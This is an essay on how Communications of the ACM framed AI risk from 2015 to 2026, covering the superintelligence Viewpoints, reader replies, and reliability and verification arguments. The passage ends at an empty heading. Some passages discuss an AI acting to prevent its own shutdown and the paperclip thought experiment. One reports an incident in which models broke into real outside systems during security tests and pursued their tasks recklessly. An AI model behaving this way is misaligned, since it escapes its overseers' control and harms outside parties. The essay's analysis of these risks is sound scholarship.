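# How Communications of the ACM framed AI risk for mainstream computer scientists

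## What the magazine is and who speaks in it

Communications of the ACM (CACM) is the monthly magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing. It carries research articles, news, columns and signed opinion. Since about 2015, its contributors have debated whether artificial intelligence (AI) will put people out of work, whether anyone can rely on its decisions, and whether it might one day cause human extinction. Most of these contributors are computer scientists writing for other computer scientists, many of whom work in fields other than AI. The magazine therefore shows how AI risk looks to mainstream computer scientists rather than to the much smaller group of people who study it full time.

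People who argue about AI risk tend to sort it by scale and by date. Near-term harms are damage that AI does now or may do soon, such as faulty decisions, bias, disinformation and lost jobs. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Arguments for taking existential risk seriously usually involve artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks a person can do, followed by superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every such task. Some writers also expect a singularity, a supposed point at which machines improve themselves so fast that they far surpass human ability. AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their designers and users intend, and it is relevant to both near-term harms and existential risk. A chatbot that flatters users who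 wanted information is misaligned, and many people who talk about extinction have in mind the same sort of failure in a superintelligence. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that ranks AI extinction risk with pandemics and nuclear war, and its date is a convenient reference point for reading the magazine's later issues.

### Readers

In its *2025 Integrated Media Planner* (2025), a brochure for advertisers, ACM claims nearly 100,000 members and gives the magazine's print and electronic circulation as 103,296. The year before, ACM (2024) put the circulation at 99,891. Membership and circulation are close because ACM sends the magazine to every member, as Communications of the ACM's *Call for Papers* notes. Ordinary dues of $99 a year include the subscription, which costs nonmembers $269. The circulation figure thus counts people who joined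 ACM and doesn't measure how many of them read the magazine.

In *CACM Impact* (2025), Terence Kelly, who chairs the magazine's Practice section, charted article downloads per issue and found that the 2024 average was 63.5% below the average for the first half of 2022. Kelly took the counts in April 2025, so the older issues had had longer to collect downloads. That must explain some of the fall, though it is hard to judge how much. For scale, the articles in the March 2021 issue had 456,053 downloads in total.

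Members receive the magazine automatically, so it also reaches computer scientists who do not follow AI safety debates and may have joined for the databases conference or the student discount. The editors want articles that suit these readers. Communications of the ACM's *Author Guidelines* state that most readers are not experts in the author's discipline and want the larger picture, with enough context to follow it. These readers can come across the argument that AI could cause human extinction, or a rebuttal of it, in the same magazine as a column on how to keep a laboratory notebook.

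These readers are not the whole profession, however. In the July 2026 issue of Communications of the ACM, James Larus, the magazine's current editor-in-chief, wrote that ACM's membership had stayed flat for three decades while computing grew explosively, and that it remained centered on the traditional academic disciplines. By his figures, membership brought in $1.4 million of ACM's $25.2 million revenue in 2024, about 6%, while the Digital Library, ACM's online archive, brought in 77%. Larus concluded that ACM had turned from a professional society into a publisher, and he had not seen its name in "the recent furious debates about the future of AI". Moshe Vardi, a former editor-in-chief, used his Communications column *Is Computing a Discipline in Crisis?* to propose that one of the professional societies convene a discussion of AI's future. Both pieces suggest that ACM was not already leading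 that discussion.

### Kinds of page

Most of the argument over AI risk in Communications of the ACM takes place in its Opinion section. Anyone may submit a piece of up to five pages with no more than ten references. The magazine welcomes controversial subjects if "facts or principled arguments" support the author's position. These articles, formerly called Viewpoints, give their authors' views, not the magazine's.

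The editorial board and the editor-in-chief review every Viewpoint submitted, and the magazine calls this peer review. But ACM's general rules for publications put opinion pieces in a category that receives a "more informal and not necessarily uniform" review by volunteers, who look mainly at whether the material matters and whether the author presents it well. These reviewers don't have to write reports. So when a Viewpoint asserts that superintelligence is impossible, or that it is close, an editor has found the case interesting and competently argued, but no referee has vouched for the conclusion.

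The same section contains the regular columns, each with recurring authors. Vinton Cerf, a Google vice president and past president of ACM, writes one and Vardi writes another. Others cover computing ethics, law and history, and Inside Risks covers the dangers of computer systems. The most familiar author of Inside Risks is the security researcher Peter G. Neumann, whose "Toward total-system trustworthiness" is listed in the June 2022 issue by researchr, a bibliography site. The magazine's author guidelines don't describe a way to submit to Inside Risks, so its range of opinion depends more on who runs it than on who writes in.

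The magazine publishes research articles in two sections. Authors can submit directly to Research and Advances, which covers the societal impact of computing as well as technical results and allows up to ten pages and 40 references. Research Highlights considers only papers nominated by one of ACM's special interest groups or a member of the section's board, so a paper on alignment needs support from one of them to appear there. The editorial board chooses among the nominees and invites an outside expert to write a one-page introduction to each paper it selects.

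Professional science writers and a network of freelancers write the magazine's news section, which takes no guest posts. For BLOG@CACM, the magazine's blog, people volunteer or recommend someone else. Bloggers write in the first person, and some posts are reprinted from their own newsletters. The print edition reproduces a selection. Letters may run to 500 words. The editors cannot print them all and prefer those that open a new discussion or add a significant point to an old one, so a shortage of printed letters against an article is weak evidence that readers agreed with it. Last Byte, the back page, carries puzzles and fiction. In any of these sections, the "100th article on ChatGPT faces a very high bar".

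None of these authors speaks for ACM, which has a separate Technology Policy Council, although one person can hold posts at both the council and the magazine. In 2026 Jeanna Matthews co-chaired the council and the Opinion section. Under the policy in ACM's planner, only volunteers make editorial decisions, so advertisers have no say in what appears. People from industry still write for the magazine. Cerf has a regular column, and one research article in the February 2024 issue is a Google case study of how much energy machine learning uses.

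### The 2008 realignment and the editors since

Vardi, a logician at Rice University, became editor-in-chief in July 2008. By then, according to ACM (2017), people saw the magazine, founded in 1958, as a narrow publication that mostly served specialists in management information systems. ACM credits Vardi with widening it to cover all the disciplines of computing, but doesn't mention society or ethics in particular. Vardi describes the turn toward society in a Communications of the ACM interview, *Considering the Impact of Technology on Society*. After the dot-com crash, John White, then ACM's chief executive, recruited Vardi to co-sponsor a study of offshoring, the movement of computing work to cheaper countries. The report came out in 2006 and made an impression. White then asked Vardi to take over the magazine, in what Vardi remembers as an "ambush" with two other senior computer scientists,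 Dave Patterson and Maria Klawe. The new team realigned the magazine around "a bigger picture of computing today, including computing and society".

Vardi came to the job through a question about work and offshoring, and work and professional ethics have remained among the main subjects of Vardi's columns. The realignment also made the magazine a natural place for later arguments about AI. A magazine for information-systems specialists would have had little reason to cover what happens if AGI arrives, a question Vardi raises in the same interview.

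Andrew Chien, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, became the ninth editor-in-chief on July 1, 2017. Larus, then a professor at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, succeeded him in 2022 (EPFL, *IC Professor to Lead Premiere Computing Publication*, 2022) and was still in the post in July 2026. Vardi and Chien stayed on as senior editors, so the 2026 masthead lists every editor-in-chief since 2008. In *Embracing Critical Voices*, published in the magazine, a new chair of its opinion section, Viewpoints, hoped for "some vigorous debate" about the good and harm that computing does.

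The largest change under Larus was to make the magazine free to read. For almost 65 years, only ACM members and people at subscribing institutions could read it. In early 2024, Communications of the ACM launched a new website and opened its whole archive and all future articles to everyone. This was an early part of ACM's plan to make everything it publishes free to read by January 2026, with authors' institutions paying instead of readers. Larus told Associations Now (2024), a trade outlet, that it is "not a trivial change" to reverse an economic model and stay in business. Articles now appear on the website first, and many, but not all, are printed later. Because anyone can read them, arguments about AI in CACM can reach readers well outside ACM.

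### Three issues, sorted

The February 2024 issue of Communications of the ACM appeared nine months after the extinction statement, when public argument about AI was loud. Of its 24 items, not counting job advertisements, 12 concern AI, judging by their titles and the one-line summaries on the contents page. The cover article, by Maarten Buyl and Tijl De Bie, deals with the limits of AI fairness. Two items discuss how code-writing language models affect the teaching of programming, and two take up professional ethics and the responsible use of AI. Murray Shanahan writes on the illusion that a chatbot is a thinking creature, and another author writes on robots that look or act human. A research paper and its introduction concern AI in systems that must respond on time. The other three are an article on energy use, an article on the hype that preceded the collapse of the AI business in the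 late 1980s, and a short story in which AI beings from another world make the fate of humanity depend on one person's decision.

The table compares that issue with the April and July 2026 issues of Communications of the ACM. Items in all three are sorted the same way, and each counts once, under its main subject.

| Risk or limitation | Feb 2024 | Apr 2026 | Jul 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching, jobs and skills | 2 | 2 | 2 |
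| Professional ethics and responsible use | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Human-like machines; effects on memory and relationships | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Reliability in time-critical systems | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Bias and fairness | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Energy use | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hype | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Geopolitical rivalry | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Integrity of research and peer review | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Privacy | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Misaligned behavior of language models | 0 | 0 | 1 |
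| The fate of humanity | 1 (fiction) | 0 | 0 |
| No risk named in title or summary | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| AI items, out of all items | 12 of 24 | 14 of 22 | 7 of 23 |

Across the three issues, 33 of the 69 items are about AI. One of them, an opinion piece by Paulo Garcia in July 2026, is about misaligned language models. No nonfiction item is about extinction. The closest is an aside by Cerf in April 2026, in a column about old software whose clocks will run out in 2036 and 2038. "Setting aside all the various apocalyptic scenarios associated with artificial intelligence", Cerf wrote, these mundane faults are just as scary, because anyone can predict them.

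Some of the sorting is open to dispute. One could drop the article on human-like robots or add a July 2026 proposal for ethical rules in an age of "supercharged" technology, but neither change would affect the rows on misalignment and extinction. A more serious weakness is that a summary gives only an article's main subject, so the table could miss a page about superintelligence in an essay on fairness. The contents pages also leave out anything that appeared only on the website. Three issues, not drawn at random, out of more than 140 since the start of 2015 cannot establish a trend or show that extinction is a rare subject in the magazine. They do show that a member could read an entire issue in 2024 or 2026, half of it about AI, and find the extinction argument only in a story.

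Nobody seems to have published a systematic count of CACM's AI coverage, but one could be built from *A Complete Bibliography of Publications in Communications of the ACM* (2025), which Nelson Beebe of the University of Utah maintains. It covers the 2020s, and an accompanying word index runs to November 2026. In the University of Utah's *Index file section A for cacm2020.bib*, "alignment" has five entries and "AGI" has one, from May 2026. Some of the "alignment" entries may be about matching genetic sequences or getting a company's departments to agree, and the "AGI" count would miss articles that spell out "artificial general intelligence". The University of Utah's *Master index for cacm2020.bib* leaves out words that occur more than 100 times, which is presumably why "AI" is not listed.

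## The argument over superintelligence, 2015 to 2017

In October 2015 Communications of the ACM printed *Rise of Concerns about AI*, a Viewpoint by Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz. Dietterich was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society. Horvitz, a former AAAI president, ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond. Over the previous year the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and others had warned that AI might threaten humanity, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued the case at length in the book *Superintelligence*. The warnings surprised AI researchers. In a video accompanying the article, Dietterich recalled hearing for years that computers were stupid, and then suddenly that they were getting too smart.

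In *Rise of Concerns about AI*, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) asked computer scientists to keep investigating loss of control, even if they thought the danger was small and distant. But Dietterich and Horvitz wanted more effort on nearer dangers, which they sorted into five classes: bugs, cyberattacks, the "Sorcerer's Apprentice", shared autonomy and socioeconomic effects.

Bugs are the most familiar risk. Engineers already test the software in autopilots and spacecraft with great care, and Dietterich and Horvitz wanted the same for AI. This was harder because nobody could guarantee how a machine-learning system would behave, especially in situations its designers had not foreseen. Dietterich and Horvitz suggested a supervising process that monitors the system, compares its behavior with the designer's core intentions, and steps in or raises an alarm when the two differ. Cyberattacks call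 for similar layers of monitoring, because an attacker could corrupt the data from which a system learns or alter the preferences and trade-offs built into it. Developers should therefore be confident that a system can survive a large attack before they let it make high-stakes decisions.

Dietterich and Horvitz used the story of the "Sorcerer's Apprentice", who enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop, to describe machines that take instructions literally. For example, a self-driving car told to reach the airport as quickly as possible might drive at 125 mph. They proposed systems that work out what people intend, consider whether most people would find the behavior reasonable, and know when to stop and "ask for directions". Work on this problem is now called AI alignment. They also treated superintelligence as part of the problem, writing that many stories of superintelligences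 out of control are "variations on this theme".

In shared autonomy, control passes back and forth between a person and a machine. Pilots have had accidents after taking over from an autopilot without a clear picture of what the aircraft was doing. Dietterich and Horvitz thought AI could help by anticipating when a person will have to take over and supplying the necessary information. They had no technical remedy for AI's effects on jobs and the distribution of wealth, and they called for work with economists and political scientists.

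Dietterich and Horvitz doubted that there would be an intelligence explosion, in which an AI designs a better AI, which designs a better one still. They wrote that such a process runs counter to what computer scientists understand about the limits that computational complexity places on learning and reasoning. For some problems, the work seems to grow so fast with the size of the problem that even a very clever machine could not keep up. But the same limits apply to people, and they don't show that human ability is near the maximum. Dietterich and Horvitz allowed that self-design "might still lead to significant jumps in competencies". They also pointed out that a machine in charge of financial markets or large weapons systems need not be very intelligent to be dangerous.

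### The January version and its readers

The Viewpoint grew out of a shorter, more dismissive piece, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), a guest post of January 26 for the blog of the Computing Community Consortium. Dietterich and Horvitz wrote there that doomsday scenarios "belong more in the realm of science fiction than science fact", a sentence they left out of the Viewpoint in October. The post called for research on three important risks: programming errors, cyberattacks and the Sorcerer's Apprentice. The Viewpoint listed five, and also called for deeper study of whether superintelligence or anything else could lead to "even temporary losses of control". Their estimate of the danger may not have changed much, since they still entertained the view that it was very small, but they now presented it to colleagues as a subject for research.

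Meanwhile, the January text had drawn a reply on LessWrong, an online forum where superintelligence was a regular subject. The thread is now titled *(misleading title removed)* because readers objected to the original title. Its author pointed out that Dietterich and Horvitz called literal obedience "not a new problem" but proposed remedies that nobody could build: machines with enough common sense to recognize a reasonable request, and machines that detect failures in their own understanding. The author's main complaint was that the two researchers did not address the idea that superintelligence makes control "qualitatively harder".

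The usual argument for that claim is that people can stop and repair a car that has misunderstood its instructions, but a system far more capable than its operators might foresee being switched off and act to prevent it, because it could not then complete its task. Its plans might also be too complicated for anyone to check. Designers could then no longer simply add "ask for directions" as a safeguard, since it only works if the system already accepts correction.

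The LessWrong poster suspected that Dietterich and Horvitz did not really believe in superintelligence and expected only an endless series of slightly better Siris. Other readers in the thread thought this unfair. One complained that the quoted excerpt broke off mid-paragraph. Another pointed out that Dietterich and Horvitz were the second and third signatories of an open letter calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. This second reader thought they wanted to calm the public and get safety research funded. The poster replied that the field did not have the problem under control and that nobody in mainstream academic AI was working on how to control a superintelligence. The second reader answered that the open letter mentioned a problem posed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small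 organization that studied this question, and that one of its researchers had presented the problem at an AAAI workshop Dietterich attended.

This is a good defence of the two researchers' intentions, and the October Viewpoint supports it. But it doesn't answer the objection, because people can sign a letter and want the research funded while underestimating how hard the problem is. A different commenter found a weak point in the argument that superintelligence is dangerous. The danger depends on an extreme superintelligence that emerges quickly and whose goals do not improve along with its intelligence, and the speed seemed most questionable to this commenter.

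### Three Viewpoints in two months

At the start of 2017 CACM published three more Viewpoints on superintelligence, all of which rejected the alarm about it. Judging by the titles listed in the dblp bibliography for *Communications of the ACM, Volume 60*, no opinion article that year argued the opposite. In October David Parnas wrote about "the real risks" of AI, by which he meant unreliable software.

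*Artificial Intelligence: Think Again*, by the entrepreneur Jerry Kaplan (2017), opened the series in January. Kaplan saw AI as a continuation of the automation that began with the industrial revolution. He attributed its recent successes to faster computers, more storage and enormous collections of digital examples, and argued that the public misread them because engineers gave their machines human voices and faces. He wrote that machines don't have minds and that there is no "they", the group with its own wishes that people imagine when they fear a robot takeover.

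It matters less than Kaplan supposed whether machines have minds, since a machine needs no feelings to pursue a badly chosen goal. Kaplan almost granted this in a remark about HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that kills its crewmates to avoid deactivation. The fault, Kaplan wrote, would lie with designers who "failed to prioritize its goals properly". Bostrom could have agreed, and added that nobody knows how to prioritize the goals of a superintelligence. Kaplan proposed certification exams before release, a basic code of ethics in the software, and a "safe mode" that a system enters when it leaves the conditions its designers built it for.

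Alan Bundy, an AI researcher at the University of Edinburgh, followed in February with *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (Bundy, 2017). He argued that believers in the singularity wrongly imagine intelligence as a single scale, rather like IQ, on which each animal has its place and AI is climbing toward our level and beyond. Bundy held that intelligence has many dimensions, and that AI systems are excellent at one thing and useless at everything else. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could not move a piece on a physical board, and Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but could not play chess. Bundy didn't think AGI was impossible in principle, but he had "lived through too many AI hype cycles" to expect it soon, and he noted that common-sense reasoning still presented many intractable problems.

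Bundy saw the danger in people who watch a machine win at Go and assume that it must be clever in other ways too. They then rely on a medical system for a disease outside its knowledge, or on a self-driving car in a situation it cannot handle. Bundy argued that AI systems should therefore have a model of their own limits, warn users when they stray beyond them, and explain their reasoning. Bundy took Dietterich and Horvitz's five classes of danger as support for this view, since all of them seemed to come from machines that are too dumb.

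Bundy maintained that such machines threaten individuals, not humanity, but his article describes a serious exception, the Strategic Defense Initiative. The Reagan administration proposed this missile defence in 1983, and it would have had to fire within seconds, without a person in the loop. Earlier warning systems had mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for an attack, and Bundy was among the computer scientists who argued that the new system might start the nuclear war it was meant to prevent. Even a dumb machine can therefore threaten humanity if someone puts it in control of certain weapons, which is close to what Dietterich and Horvitz had written about autonomous systems with access to dangerous resources.

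In the same issue, Dubhashi and Lappin (2017) presented the extinction argument more fully than Kaplan or Bundy did. They retold Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine whose only goal, making paper clips, is harmless in itself but becomes dangerous as the machine becomes more capable. The machine adopts further goals that serve the main one, and it might eventually turn every available resource, including people, into paper clips.

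They answered that nothing in the AI of 2017 was leading to such a machine. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known proponent of the singularity, relied on Moore's law, the exponential growth in the power of computer chips. But Moore's law describes hardware, and AI advances in irregular spurts. Deep learning, which trains large artificial neural networks, had succeeded almost entirely in "supervised" settings, where people first label many examples, such as photographs tagged with what they show, but most data has no labels. The successes were in narrow tasks, and the algorithms did not improve themselves in the way an intelligence explosion requires. Copying the brain would not be a quicker route either. Scientists had mapped essentially the whole nervous system of a nematode worm by 2006 and still understood little about how its simple brain works.

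Dubhashi and Lappin concluded that much, if not all, of the case for extinction risk "seems to rest on mere logical possibility". Many other disasters are also logically possible, and before acting on one, people need to estimate how likely it is and understand its causes well enough to know what to do. They thought climate change and gene editing met this standard but superintelligence did not. They were more favorable to technical safety work based on real machine-learning systems, and they considered job losses a real threat.

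They concluded that the probability of the singularity is "exceedingly small, at least within the foreseeable future", but conceded in the same sentence that a meaningful estimate is hard to compute. If nobody understands the technology well enough to support a high estimate, it is hard to see how anyone can support a very low one.

### Letters and other replies

Readers wrote in to object to the February articles. One argued, in a letter that Communications of the ACM printed in March under the heading "Address the Consequences of AI in Advance", that both articles relied heavily on the claim that Moore's law is not directly relevant. The complaint has some force. If Moore's law proves nothing, Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity around 2045 loses its support, but superintelligence could still arrive by another route. The complaint is somewhat unfair, however, because both articles made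 other arguments. Bundy considered the single scale of intelligence a more crucial mistake, and Dubhashi and Lappin made an argument about labels.

In April Abramson, a reader from Virginia, accused Bundy of reducing AI to four famous systems. Abramson pointed out that deep learning already matched people on some tests of vision and speech recognition and powered surveillance systems and home assistants, and predicted that newer techniques would need less labeled data and lead toward software that could improve itself. Abramson argued that smart machines were not harmless just because those four programs were narrow by design, and thought that they threatened humanity indirectly. Bundy replied that the programs were narrow because nobody knew how to build AGI, not by design, and that Abramson had made the error described in the Viewpoint, extrapolating from success in one area to success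 everywhere. Bundy had the stronger argument on the facts of 2017, but Abramson's guess about labeled data and self-improvement has held up better since.

Specialists in AI safety argued with opponents other than CACM's Viewpoint writers. *Replies to people who argue against worrying about long-term AI safety risks* (Muehlhauser, 2015), a list with later additions, collects 19 replies to critics such as the AI researchers Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, but none to a CACM Viewpoint. Muehlhauser labeled the replies by the point in dispute. The most common label, on seven of the 19, is "timelines", meaning how soon advanced AI might arrive.

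Timing was also the main point of dispute in CACM. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, and a colleague addressed it in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to another critic, Oren Etzioni. They noted that Bostrom does not claim that superhuman AI is imminent. The argument is that it would be dangerous whenever it came and that preparation might take a long time. Evidence that AI was narrow in 2017 was therefore a reason to think superhuman AI was not close, but it did not rebut this argument. Russell also complained that Etzioni had misconstrued how Russell answered a survey of researchers. Kaplan, like Dubhashi and Lappin, appealed to what most AI researchers believed, and the dispute over the survey is a reason to treat such appeals with care.

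### Premises that have failed

The claim that AI is narrow was true of the systems Bundy listed, but it is false of the leading models of 2026. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, November 2026) described general-purpose models that design proteins, formerly a job for specialized software, although specialized models still helped to choose the candidates. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) introduced a test that gives AI agents real freelance projects of many kinds. The best agent at the time did at least as well as a human professional on 2.5% of the projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% on the same test. AI agents still fall short of professionals on most of the projects, but Deep Blue could not have attempted any of them.

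Dependence on labeled data ended sooner. A language model first learns by predicting the next word in ordinary text, which already contains the right answer, so nobody has to label anything. OpenAI trained its first GPT model this way on thousands of books and released it in June 2018, 16 months after Dubhashi and Lappin's article. Developers still use human ratings and worked examples to shape a model afterward, and people wrote most of the text it learns from. But Dubhashi and Lappin had described it as an obstacle that most data is unlabeled, and developers could now use that data for training.

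Their statement that AI does not improve itself has proved only partly wrong. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026). It estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and it attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the assessment.

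*Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (Decrypt, October 2026) reported that Google DeepMind, by contrast, had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026). The two statements are hard to reconcile. At Anthropic, at least, AI now helps people build better AI. No laboratory has reported a loop that runs without people, and a doubling of speed is well short of an explosion. Dietterich and Horvitz's "significant jumps in competencies" describes the position in 2026 better than either Kurzweil's singularity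 or Kaplan's steady automation.

### Arguments that survive

Bundy predicted that the areas where AI succeeds would widen and that its areas of dumbness would narrow but not disappear. His prediction has held up well. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own research, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2 on this work, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index. A reader who relied on the index alone would have made the same mistake that Bundy accused Abramson of making.

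Bundy was also right, against Kurzweil, that faster chips would not be enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic (December 2026) attributes most of the recent growth in what models can do to better algorithms, though it calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for research. This does not mean that progress will be slow, because new algorithms can arrive quickly and AI now helps to find them.

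Dubhashi and Lappin's demand for evidence is also still reasonable. Broad ability does not show that a superintelligence would be hostile to human interests or impossible to control, and the failure of their premises does not show that extinction is likely rather than just possible. But that failure does remove most of their grounds for calling the probability exceedingly small. Defending that estimate today requires a different argument, perhaps that progress will slow or that people will learn to control the machines in time.

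The distinction between smart and dumb machines has held up less well than the engineering advice that came with it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. They had the skill to break in but lacked the judgment to stop, so they fit both of Bundy's categories. The cases are also a fair example of the Sorcerer's Apprentice problem. Bundy and Kaplan had both asked for systems that detect when they are outside the conditions they were built for, and Dietterich and Horvitz had asked for a separate process that intervenes when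 a system's behavior departs from its designer's intentions.

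## Reliability, jobs and professional ethics as the main risks, 2016 to 2024

Bundy's belief that dumb machines are more dangerous than smart ones has a long history in software engineering. David Parnas, one of its oldest defenders, resigned in 1985 from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative because he thought nobody could make its software trustworthy. Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, insisted that his conclusions did not rest on political judgments. Three years later, Parnas (1988) judged AI by the same standard and described many of its celebrated techniques as ad hoc, "cut and try" methods that would not lead to trustworthy products.

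### Programs that usually work

Parnas (2017) restated the case in *The Real Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, the Inside Risks column of October 2017. He mentioned the fears that AI would make people superfluous or help authoritarian governments, then raised a different concern, that AI methods can produce untrustworthy and sometimes dangerous devices.

Parnas mainly criticized heuristics, rules of thumb based on experience rather than theory. An early doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon, where he studied, defined a heuristic program as one that "does not always get the right answer". People can use rules of thumb fairly safely because they usually notice when a rule gives a stupid result, but a computer follows the rule anyway. Parnas would allow a program to use heuristics to choose among or rank acceptable answers, or to speed up a search that will either find a solution or establish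 that none exists. In both cases, a bad guess may waste time but cannot produce a wrong answer.

Most of the column consists of stories from the 1960s. As an examiner of a 1967 thesis, Parnas tested a program that supposedly understood drawings and typed questions about them. It had worked in its author's demonstration, but Parnas repeatedly found inputs that made it fail. Herbert Simon, the thesis supervisor and a founder of AI, replied that the system "was not designed for antagonistic users". Another thesis described an AI program that generated parsers, the parts of compilers that break programs into their components. Robert Floyd, an expert on parsing, complained that nobody could say which grammars the program could handle. He could prove that existing mathematical methods handled more, so the program looked impressive only to people who did not know the mathematics.

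Parnas also distrusted the term "artificial intelligence." He had first heard it more than 50 years earlier and was still waiting for a scientific definition. A product sold as AI might contain sound logic or heuristics with unknown limits, and buyers can't tell which from the name. He therefore advised readers to ask developers what they mean by the term.

The magazine printed a reader's letter about the column in January 2018. In *Toward an Equation that Anticipates AI Risks*, Kartoun (2018) pointed out that people had committed atrocities with swords, rope and horses, and that simple devices could be a greater threat than "any undefined super AI". Kartoun proposed an equation for AI risk, modeled on the one astronomers use to estimate the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy. Kartoun also attributed to Parnas the fear that AI would make people superfluous. Parnas replied that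 he did not have this fear, and that no formula could reliably predict the risk of something nobody had defined. This reply is too strong, because people can estimate how often a particular system fails without settling what counts as AI. Parnas was also willing to generalize about the dangers of "AI methods".

Some of the column was out of date when it appeared. Parnas wrote that conventional algorithms had outperformed neural networks in several experiments, but neural networks already led the field in recognizing images and speech. He also offered a CAPTCHA, the distorted letters that some websites ask visitors to type, as evidence that character recognition was unsolved, but software can now read them. His best point was that programs that almost always work are dangerous, because people learn to depend on them and may not notice a failure or be able to manage without the program. This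 danger could increase as AI improves.

Bertrand Meyer, another software engineering researcher, took a similar position on BLOG@CACM. Meyer called the most menacing risk in AI "stuff that does not work", and gave the example of a translation program that reversed who loved whom in a simple Russian sentence. A program that read diplomatic messages might make the same mistake about which country had attacked which. Meyer was willing to endorse a petition against autonomous weapons but was astonished that it listed oppression and violence among the risks and left out the possibility that the weapons would malfunction.

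Small error rates are a particular worry for software engineers because mistakes compound in a large program. A translator or a medical image analyzer, by contrast, is useful if it makes fewer mistakes than the alternative. Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, written for CACM, repeats Edsger Dijkstra's calculation that a system of *N* modules, each independently correct with probability *p*, is correct with probability *p*^*N*. If *p* is 99.9%, that is about 37% for 1,000 modules and below 1% for 5,000. Meyer proposed that AI should help write both the program and a precise specification of what it must do, while a separate tool checks mathematically that the two agree. AI has since become much better at writing machine-checkable proofs, so this is more practical than it was in 2025, though somebody still has to judge whether the specification describes what people want.

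### Proofs about neural networks

Neural networks were both the programs that most needed checking and the hardest to check. In *Learning Machine Learning*, Lewis and Denning (2018) argued that nobody could trust a neural network in medicine or weapons control when it met a situation unlike its training data. They saw no more hope of interpreting the enormous matrix of numbers a network learns than of finding a person's motives in a brain scan. They recommended experimenting with networks and building trust slowly. They saw little threat of superintelligence so far, although they were impressed that AlphaGo Zero had learned Go by playing against itself, without human examples.

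*Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2021), published in CACM, began with failures such as a vision system that fails to recognize a stop sign with graffiti on it. It listed the properties people want from trustworthy computing, including reliability, safety, security and privacy, and the further properties they want from AI, including accuracy, robustness, fairness and explanations. Some of these conflict. A designer might give up some accuracy for fairness, and there are several reasonable mathematical definitions of fairness that no single system can satisfy together.

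Wing proposed formal verification, which means proving that a system has a property in every case the proof covers, instead of testing cases one at a time. The usual notation is *M* ⊨ *P*, read as "*M* satisfies *P*". *M* is the program, or a model of it, and *P* is the property, such as the program's parts never waiting for each other forever. Engineers often add assumptions about the program's surroundings, *E*, and prove *E*, *M* ⊨ *P*. For machine learning, Wing proposed *D*, *M* ⊨ *P*, where *D* includes both the data used to build and test the model and the data it will process later.

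Deciding what *D* should contain is hard. Requiring a proof to cover every conceivable kind of data would be too demanding, since a model is only meant to work in certain conditions. Somebody therefore has to describe data that nobody has seen yet, and will probably rely on the same assumptions used to build the model. To avoid this circularity, Wing suggested checking the description with separate statistical tools, or starting with one simple enough for people to inspect and then refining it. She also acknowledged that properties such as transparency and ethical use may never have a mathematical definition, and that properties without one cannot be verified.

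In *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2022) pursued the same goal of AI systems with strong and ideally provable assurances that they meet mathematical requirements. They cited Dietterich and Horvitz's 2015 Viewpoint for the risks, and Wing's article on trustworthy AI. The two research articles kept Parnas's demand that somebody be able to show that a program is right, but not his advice to keep heuristics out of important decisions. They accepted that people would use machine learning for such decisions and looked for ways to prove things about it.

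This work overlaps with AI alignment. *P* specifies what people want from the system, and if it omits something they care about, the system can satisfy *P* and still do harm, as in the Sorcerer's Apprentice. Wing seems to have noticed the connection. Wing's slides for an October 2024 keynote, also titled *Trustworthy AI*, list the CACM article beside "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI", by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. Bengio is one of the best-known AI researchers to warn that AI could cause human extinction.

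The approach is much easier to apply to a car's vision system than to a highly capable general-purpose agent. Engineers can define what it means to recognize a stop sign in the rain, but nobody has written down *P* for "do what the user would want" across every task. An agent that acts in the world also changes the data it later receives, which makes *D* harder to describe. Parnas and Meyer were concerned with machines that do their jobs badly and did not discuss machines that competently pursue the wrong goal.

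### Automation that works

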